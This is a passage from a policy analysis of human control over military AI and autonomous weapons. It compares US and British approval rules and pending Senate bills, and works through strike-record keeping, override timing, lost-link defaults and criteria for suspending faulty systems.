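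This pressure matters more because many counter-drone weapons are exempt from the senior review. The ordinary approvals that Hegseth is speeding up may be the only ones those weapons receive.

### Britain's risk tiers

Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, including software that only gives advice. Project teams assess the ethical risks, and projects with greater risks need more senior approval, up to ministers for the most serious. Each major defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

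The American directive requires senior review only for autonomous weapons that are not exempt. A program that estimates civilian deaths does not need this review, and a ship's gun used on an empty sea may be exempt. Under the British scheme, the same program could be referred to a minister.

The British scheme is better suited to target generation and decision support, but it depends heavily on the initial risk rating. A team that wants its program in service soon has a reason to rate the risk as moderate. The American test is cruder, but it is harder to argue a system into a lower category, since a weapon that chooses its own targets counts as autonomous however safe its makers think it is. Britain could add a short list of functions that always go to the top tier, and the United States could add tiers for software.

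### Control requirements in Congress

Because the Pentagon can replace its own directive, several members of Congress tried in 2026 to put the directive's requirements into law. Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the most influential proposal, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*.

The bill would require reviews before development and before fielding, and each approval would last three years. It would also forbid using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and using autonomous weapons to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The three-year limit is the clearest improvement on the directive, but the bill is otherwise weaker than it looks.

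It would give the decision to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. The policy office would lose its veto. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved system would also count as approved, so a series of small updates could extend approval to a system quite different from the original.

The bill covers AI capabilities as well as weapons, but its exceptions include autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A supplier could argue that this exempts target-generation software. The bill sorts AI capabilities into two risk levels based on privacy and how a failure would affect the department's mission. These criteria don't mention civilian deaths. Another clause lets the under secretary waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year" during a conflict. The drafters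 may have meant "no longer than".

One sensible exception would let the defence secretary approve a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. Congress's defence committees would have 30 days to object. The department would rightly bear the burden of proof.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its draft of the annual defence act in June. The draft would require operator supervision, a way to stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's test office would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

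The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the details to the department.

On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. The June provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in that text, both chambers pass it and the president signs it. The negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes sections on standards for autonomous counter-drone weapons and on the availability of the test office's annual reports, which the office had removed from its website.

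### Limits set by suppliers

A supplier can add another layer of permission by restricting how customers use its model. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts that on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it.

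American forces were striking Iran the next day, with Claude still in Maven. Removing a model from a system that thousands of people use takes months, far longer than cancelling its permission on paper.

Other laboratories, including OpenAI and xAI, accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard. OpenAI agreed to it at the end of February and published some of its contract terms. Those terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction is limited because the department's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but does not require a person to approve each attack.

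Trump's June memorandum says that companies must not be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it without government approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum doesn't explicitly forbid contractual limits, but Hegseth's January order leaves little room for them.

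The case against supplier limits is partly democratic. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a general should not have to ask a software firm whether a lawful attack is acceptable. The case is also practical, since soldiers who relied on a model might die if its supplier could switch it off during a battle. The ban on unapproved changes also helps with human control, because an overnight update could make every test result out of date.

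Defenders of supplier limits can reply that a company often knows better than its customer where its model fails. Few people would call it undemocratic for a helicopter manufacturer to refuse to certify an aircraft above a certain altitude. Restricting a system to "lawful" use is also a weak limit when the law does not specify how much human control a weapon needs.

A company should be free to state its limits before signing a contract, and to turn the contract down. It should not keep a switch for enforcing those limits during an operation. A supplier's limits can't be the main safeguard, because a government can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did. Anyone who thinks fully autonomous weapons need strict limits should want those limits in law, so that they apply whichever model the Pentagon buys.

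### One strike file

An investigator can later check these permissions only if each one leaves a record. This would apply, for example, if a target-generation program proposed the warehouse at the edge of town that may hold rockets.

The *fielding permission* names version 4.2 of the program. Officials approved this version in March for one year. The approval covers buildings in open country and small towns, but not people, and refers to the test results and the legal review.

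In the *mission permission*, dated 10 June, the commander allows the program's use in one border district for 14 days, sets the score at which the program proposes a building, and assigns four reviewers. Each reviewer can check 12 files a day, so the program may send them at most 48 a day. If one reviewer falls ill, the limit drops to 36.

On 14 June the program proposes the warehouse as a target. A reviewer examines the images before seeing the score, asks a linguist to listen to an intercepted call, and notes that people work in the workshop next door during the day. The *attack permission* allows one small bomb between 01:00 and 04:00 on 16 June, if a check in the hour before the strike shows that the workshop is empty.

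The aircraft is late and would arrive at 04:40. The permission has lapsed, so the crew return to base. That afternoon the supplier delivers version 4.3, which nobody has approved for the mission. Headquarters keeps it off the network until testers have examined it. The warehouse file remains valid because the call and the images support it independently of the program. The commander approves a new attack for the following night, and the bomb destroys the warehouse.

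Three days later, a family reports that a relative was sleeping in the workshop and died. The record would need to contain at least the following:

| Item | Entry in the warehouse file | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| System version | 4.2, with its settings and threshold | Whether the approval covered the software |
| Data seen | Copies of the images and the call, with dates | What people knew at the time |
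| Recommendation | "Weapons store", with the score and the program's summary | Whether the program was wrong, and how |
| Reviewer | A named analyst for the file, another for the final check | Who was responsible for each judgement |
| Time spent | 34 minutes on the file, 6 minutes on the final check | Whether the check could have been serious |
| Reasons | Evidence for and against, and why the commander approved | Whether anyone considered the workshop |

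The record should contain copies of the data rather than links to it. Otherwise, someone could correct the database after the strike and erase the evidence of what the analyst saw. For a language model, the record should also contain the prompt and the exact answer, because running the model again may produce a different answer.

Suppose the log shows that the second analyst opened an ordinary night image, which looked empty, but not the thermal image, which showed a warm shape in the workshop. Investigators who read only those entries would blame the analyst. But the log also shows that the analyst had ten final checks to make that hour, or six minutes for each, because a superior had halved the night shift, so the superior needs to explain that decision as well.

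### Responsibility and its limits

Criminal responsibility usually depends on what someone knew and intended, so a good record can clear people as well as convict them. An analyst whose objection was overruled by the commander can use the record to prove it. In the Minab case, such a record would show which commanders bypassed the warnings about old intelligence, what reasons they gave, and whether the people who later approved the strike knew.

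A record can also make responsibility less fair if it contains little more than the reviewer's click, because the most junior person involved becomes the easiest to blame. Armies should therefore also log decisions by senior officers and officials, such as setting the threshold, deciding on staffing and demanding more targets.

Reviewers may respond to logging by protecting themselves. If 400 of 500 files give the same reason in the same words, the reviewers are probably pasting it. Investigators should treat the pasting as a sign that reviewers have too much work before they treat it as misconduct.

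Commanders may also object that records take time. Software can store nearly everything in the table automatically, so the reviewer only has to write the reasons. If that takes two minutes a file, it adds a total of 96 minutes a day across the four reviewers in the example.

Single-use drones are a harder case, because the explosion destroys whatever data they have stored. The unit that launches them can still record the software version, target profile, search area and time limit before launch, and keep any video sent back. If the link fails early, investigators may never learn why the drone selected its target. An army that accepts this gap should at least keep such drones away from places where it expects civilians.

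### What outsiders could verify

Cleared inspectors, such as a parliamentary committee's staff, can read complete files, and they need only a sample. Suppose 5% of 3,000 strike files lack a valid permission. If inspectors choose 60 files at random, they have about a 5% chance of missing all the defective ones. The inspectors must choose the files themselves, because the force would select its best work.

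People without clearance can check less, but a force could still publish how many systems it has approved, how many waivers it has granted, how many proposals its reviewers rejected and how long a typical review took. None of these figures would reveal a source or a target.

The force could also publish a *hash* of each day's log. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. Investigators who obtain the log years later can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the log is almost certainly unchanged since the hash was published. The force should add a long random number to each log before calculating the hash. Otherwise, an enemy could guess the contents of a short log and check each guess against the published hash.

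A matching hash does not show that the entries were true when staff wrote them, or that staff recorded every attack. To check this, inspectors need a count of attacks from a source outside the force. If satellite images and local witnesses establish that the force hit 340 buildings in a district, but the logs contain permissions for only 300, inspectors should ask who approved the other 40.

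## Override, abort and deactivation

An *override* lets a person prevent an attack from going wrong by rejecting a recommendation, stopping the attack or switching the system off in time. Most proposed rules provide for one, though some of these provisions are very weak. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that people can deactivate autonomous weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons contain a mechanism that destroys or disables them. The "and/or" might allow a drone that nobody can recall, as long as its battery eventually runs out and disables it.

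### Four kinds of override

A staff officer *rejects a recommendation* by taking a warehouse off a target list. A pilot *calls off an attack* by steering a drone away from a truck when a bus pulls up beside it, but the drone is still armed and may attack something else a minute later. An operator *switches off a weapon* by ordering the drone to land and disarm itself. An official *suspends a class of systems* by grounding every drone with the same software after one has hit an ambulance.

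| Override | Information | Time | Communications | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a recommendation | Evidence from outside the software | Minutes or hours, before anyone acts on it | A way to reach whoever acts next | Freedom to refuse without asking permission |
| Calling off an attack | A current view of the target | Seconds or minutes | A link to the crew or weapon that lasts almost until impact | Anyone who can see the problem |
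| Switching off a weapon | Where it is, what it is doing and how it will stop | Before its next attack | A link, a switch on the weapon or a timer inside it | The operator or mission commander |
| Suspending a class | Incident reports from every unit, and a list of who has which version | Hours, before the fault recurs | Orders to every unit, with confirmation | An official responsible for the whole force |

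Stopping an attack should require less authority than starting one. A corporal who sees children beside a targeted truck should be able to call off the attack without asking anyone, since the worst result is usually that the truck escapes. Grounding 500 drones could leave troops elsewhere without protection, so someone who knows what those troops depend on should make that decision.

Operators also need to know what a weapon will do after they switch it off. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Senate in June, would require clear procedures for operators to terminate and disable "all weapon system functions". Disabling everything works for a gun on the ground, but a drone that lost its navigation would fall on whatever was below. Its "off" command should therefore disarm the warhead first and keep its other functions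 running until it lands.

### The time budget

Suppose a drone will hit its target 30 seconds after selecting it. The operator's video arrives 2 seconds late. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice that the target is a bus and another 10 to decide to stop the attack, and the command takes 2 seconds to reach the drone.

| Step | Duration | Left from 30 seconds | Left from 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
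| Video reaches the operator | 2 seconds | 28 | 13 |
| Operator notices the problem | 8 seconds | 20 | 5 |
| Operator decides | 10 seconds | 10 | −5 |
| Command reaches the drone | 2 seconds | 8 | −7 |

An override command that takes 22 seconds to arrive gets there 8 seconds before impact if the window is 30 seconds, but 7 seconds after impact if the window is 15 seconds. In the second case, the operator has a stop button that cannot prevent the impact, and might still be blamed for not pressing it in time.

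If the drone needs 3 of the 8 seconds to turn away, 5 remain, and an operator who takes 16 seconds to decide instead of 10 will be too late.

An army can shorten some of the steps. An alarm that puts the selected target in the middle of the screen might cut the time to notice it from 8 seconds to 3. A rule agreed before the mission, such as stopping for anything that could be a bus, might cut the time to decide from 10 seconds to 4. Together, these changes would reduce the total from 22 seconds to 11, which just fits a 15-second window if the drone needs 3 seconds to turn. Making the drone wait for approval is safer, because if the operator is slow, the drone may miss a chance to hit a truck but won't hit a bus by default.

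The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an *operator-supervised* weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A drone does not meet that definition if its operator has 15 seconds to intervene but needs 22. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from senior review, so anyone claiming the exemption should have to show, using measurements from ordinary crews, that operators have enough time to intervene.

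Schiff's bill says that tests "may include" checks on whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject recommendations. These checks should be compulsory. Testers could put a bus in some of the scenes and count how many stop commands arrive before the simulated impact.

### One operator, several weapons

If the operator is watching ten drones and two select targets at the same moment, the operator finishes with the first after 20 seconds. The operator then needs 8 more seconds to notice the problem with the second, 10 to decide and 2 to send the command. The command arrives after 40 seconds, but the second drone hits its target after 30. The operator can deal with both only if the second drone selects its target at least 10 seconds after the first.

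If each drone selects targets at random times, about once every ten minutes, there is a 14% chance that another drone started an attack in the 10 seconds before any given attack. About one attack in seven would therefore go ahead without effective supervision, even if the operator never looked away from the screen. With 20 drones, the figure is 27%.

Real attacks also cluster, because drones searching the same road find the same convoy. If all ten drones select targets at once, the operator can check only one in time. A single command that stops all ten still takes 22 seconds, but it may end nine justified attacks along with the wrongful one. The army could instead limit the drones to starting one attack every 20 seconds, which would give the operator time to check each attack but let some of the convoy escape.

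### When the link fails

Jamming, hills or a broken antenna can cut the link altogether. The weapon then follows a default that people chose before launch.

| Default | Safer when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The route is clear and the weapon can still navigate | It carries a live warhead over friendly troops, or leads the enemy to the launch site |
| Loiter (circle and wait) | The link will probably recover soon, and the ground below is empty | It runs out of power, or drifts if satellite navigation fails too |
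| Self-neutralise (disarm or destroy itself) | Nobody is underneath, or the enemy might capture the weapon | Falling wreckage or a faulty fuse can still kill |
| Continue | A person has chosen the specific target, and little can change before impact | Nobody can act on new information |

A weapon can combine these. A drone might circle for two minutes, then fly home if it can still navigate, and otherwise disarm itself and come down in a field its operators chose in advance.

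The "continue" default needs the strongest justification, especially if the weapon is still searching for a target. Tan describes the V2U, a Russian munition deployed in February 2025, which can operate where jamming blocks radio control and reportedly can select and attack targets without an operator. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) recounts an earlier attack near Bakhmut in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants, probably the first people such weapons had killed. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If the drones had no link to an operator, people could control that attack only beforehand, by choosing the area and finding out who was in it.

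The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from responding to lost communications by attacking targets that an operator had not already selected. The department left this clause out of the 2023 version. That version still requires a weapon to stop or request further input if it cannot keep to its commander's limits, but losing communications does not by itself require it to stop.

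Schiff's bill would restore the clause and extend it to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. It covers individual targets, specific groups and "general classes" of target that an operator has not previously selected. This could mean that an operator must select each tank, or, on a looser reading, that selecting "tanks" before launch is enough, in which case a weapon like the V2U could comply. The drafters should clarify which reading they intend.

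The best-developed rules on self-neutralisation are those for mines. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from a distance. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A rule for drones should likewise set a deadline and a maximum failure rate, which the December Geneva draft did not do. The deadline should be much shorter, since a drone's mission may last only an hour.

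### Protecting the stop command

A radio link that lets an operator stop a weapon also gives the enemy something to attack. The enemy might block the stop command, or imitate the operator to switch weapons off or redirect them. If drones turn back whenever they lose contact, jamming becomes an easy way to stop them, which tempts armies to let drones continue without contact.

Removing the link would prevent this interference, but the operator would also lose control of the drone. A better approach is to match the safeguards to the harm a forged command could do. A forged order to stop or return wastes an attack, but one to add a target or extend the search area could kill civilians, so a drone should accept orders of the second kind only with much stronger proof of who sent them, or not at all after launch.

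A forged stop command is also dangerous in air defence, because it could leave a ship or city exposed to a missile. A switch beside the crew is harder for an enemy to reach than a remote one.

None of this guarantees a working link. If jamming is likely to cut the link on 60 of 100 flights, the commander should plan all 100 as if nobody could stop them, and limit their area and duration strictly enough to make that acceptable.

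### Defensive weapons

Crews cannot approve each shot at an incoming missile, but they can control a ship's gun through its settings, such as the directions, heights and speeds it covers. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second takes five minutes to cover 75 kilometres, so a crew that learns of it at that distance has plenty of time to exclude its route or switch the gun off. The crew needs this information from a separate source, such as air traffic control, because the gun's own radar may misidentify the airliner.

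According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft defence act would require fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Manual control is useful when a crew has minutes, but when a missile is 10 seconds away, firing by hand may be no better than letting the gun fire automatically. Schiff's bill would require senior review of supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles if the area they cover includes dense populations or essential civilian infrastructure. Reviewers would have to certify that the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. The review requirement might not have covered the Patriots that shot down allied aircraft in 2003, so it should also apply to areas with heavy friendly air traffic.

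### Why advisory software needs more than a button

Rejecting a recommendation can be hard even when the software cannot carry it out alone. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, gives an example. At 02:47 a commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met have spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, and there is no set procedure.

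The commander has the authority to refuse the AI's recommendation but little means of judging whether to do so. The article suggests five questions for the legal officer to ask, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful and where the data behind the recommendation came from. The questions are good, but 30 seconds leaves six seconds to ask and answer each one.

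Staff could ask most of these questions earlier. The target was one of seven that the headquarters had been working on since the previous shift. At 20 minutes each, checking all seven would take two hours and 20 minutes. The commander would then only have to find out what had changed since the check. If nobody had checked the target, the commander should refuse, unless the delay would expose people to an imminent attack.

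The article also proposes a second approver for riskier strikes. This helps only if the second approver looks at different evidence from the first, such as a new drone image.

Officers can refuse to approve a strike, but they also need protection from blame when they do. If an officer refuses to approve a strike on a suspected rocket launcher and the launcher kills six soldiers an hour later, everyone will hear about the deaths. But nobody may ever learn that a refusal saved a farmer whose trailer had been mistaken for a launcher. Superiors should judge a refusal by what the officer knew at the time, as the law judges a decision to attack.

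### What rejection rates show

Armies that use officers' rejection rate to judge whether they feel free to refuse recommendations can easily misread it. Suppose two headquarters each review 1,000 recommended targets. At the first, 20 are wrong and reviewers reject only those 20. At the second, 200 are wrong and reviewers reject 100 of them and no others. The second may look more independent because its rejection rate is 10%, compared with 2% at the first, but it approves 100 wrong targets and the first approves none.

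A change in the rate at which reviewers reject proposals is also ambiguous. A fall from 10% to 4% could mean that the software has improved, that reviewers have stopped reading them, or that analysts now remove doubtful proposals before reviewers see them. Setting a minimum rate would make the figure useless, because staff could meet it by rejecting proposals at random.

The rejection rate is more informative when reviewers receive comparable files. Suppose a force assigns files at random and most reviewers reject about 8%. If one reviewer rejects none of 100 files, a supervisor should find out why, because a reviewer who worked like the others would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing so. If reviewers reject 8% at the start of a shift and 2% at the end, fatigue is a likely explanation. Neither comparison shows which rejections were correct, so the force still needs to test reviewers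 with planted errors.

### Suspending a class of systems

Copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so one wrongful attack may reveal a fault in every system that runs it. The Department of Defense's principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct such behaviour. But Directive 3000.09 does not specify which incidents should take a system out of service or who may return it.

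The December draft by the GGE on LAWS says states must have effective ways to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL, without requiring suspension. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the American defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Reporting helps, but a force also needs triggers that work before a committee has met. The following would be a reasonable start:

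| Trigger | What to suspend | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A system misidentifies a protected person or object and an attack follows | That version, wherever the same mistake could recur | Investigators find the cause, and testers show that the correction works |
| A weapon attacks outside its area, time limit or permitted targets | Every copy of that version | Testers reproduce the fault and show that it is gone |
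| A weapon fails to obey a stop command that reached it | Every weapon with the same control software | Stop commands work in repeated trials, including under interference |
| Failures exceed the rate that earlier tests supported | Missions in the conditions where the failures occurred | New tests in those conditions support an acceptable rate |

Near misses also matter, because a drone that does not respond to a stop command and hits an empty field may have the same fault as one that hits a clinic.

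Any operator should be able to stop their own weapon, and any unit commander should be able to ground the unit's weapons. A duty officer who sees reports from the whole force should be able to suspend an entire class of weapon within hours. Restarting should take longer and require sign-off from the officials who approved fielding, because the incident that prompted the stop casts doubt on the evidence they relied on.

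Schiff's bill would leave more to the commander. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within its limits, it must stop until an operator and a commander have assessed the deficiencies and recommended changes. That suits a single aborted attack, but if every copy of the weapon has the same fault, a commander who needs the weapons soon should not decide whether it has been fixed.

Suspending a weapon can lead to deaths among the troops who rely on it, and an enemy might stage an incident to trigger a suspension. Suppose 500 drones each fly two missions a day, and a fault causes one wrongful attack in every 2,000 missions. During a ten-day investigation, the army would expect five more wrongful attacks if it kept flying, and would lose 10,000 missions if it stopped. But if missions near towns are 20% of the total and account for 90% of the wrongful attacks, suspending only those would cancel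 2,000 missions and prevent 4.5 wrongful attacks on average.

The 2003 ban on the Patriot's fully automatic mode was also a partial suspension, but it would not have prevented the shootdown of the F/A-18, because the operators themselves mistook the aircraft for a missile. Commanders should therefore revisit an emergency restriction once investigators know more about the cause.

With advisory software, a force should also withdraw and recheck every target that depends on recommendations the faulty version has already made. This is much easier if the target files record the software version.

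Staff also need to be able to work without the software, because a suspension may come as suddenly as the order to stop using Claude did. A headquarters could prepare by running one shift a month without its main model. It would then find out which tasks its staff can no longer do without the model.
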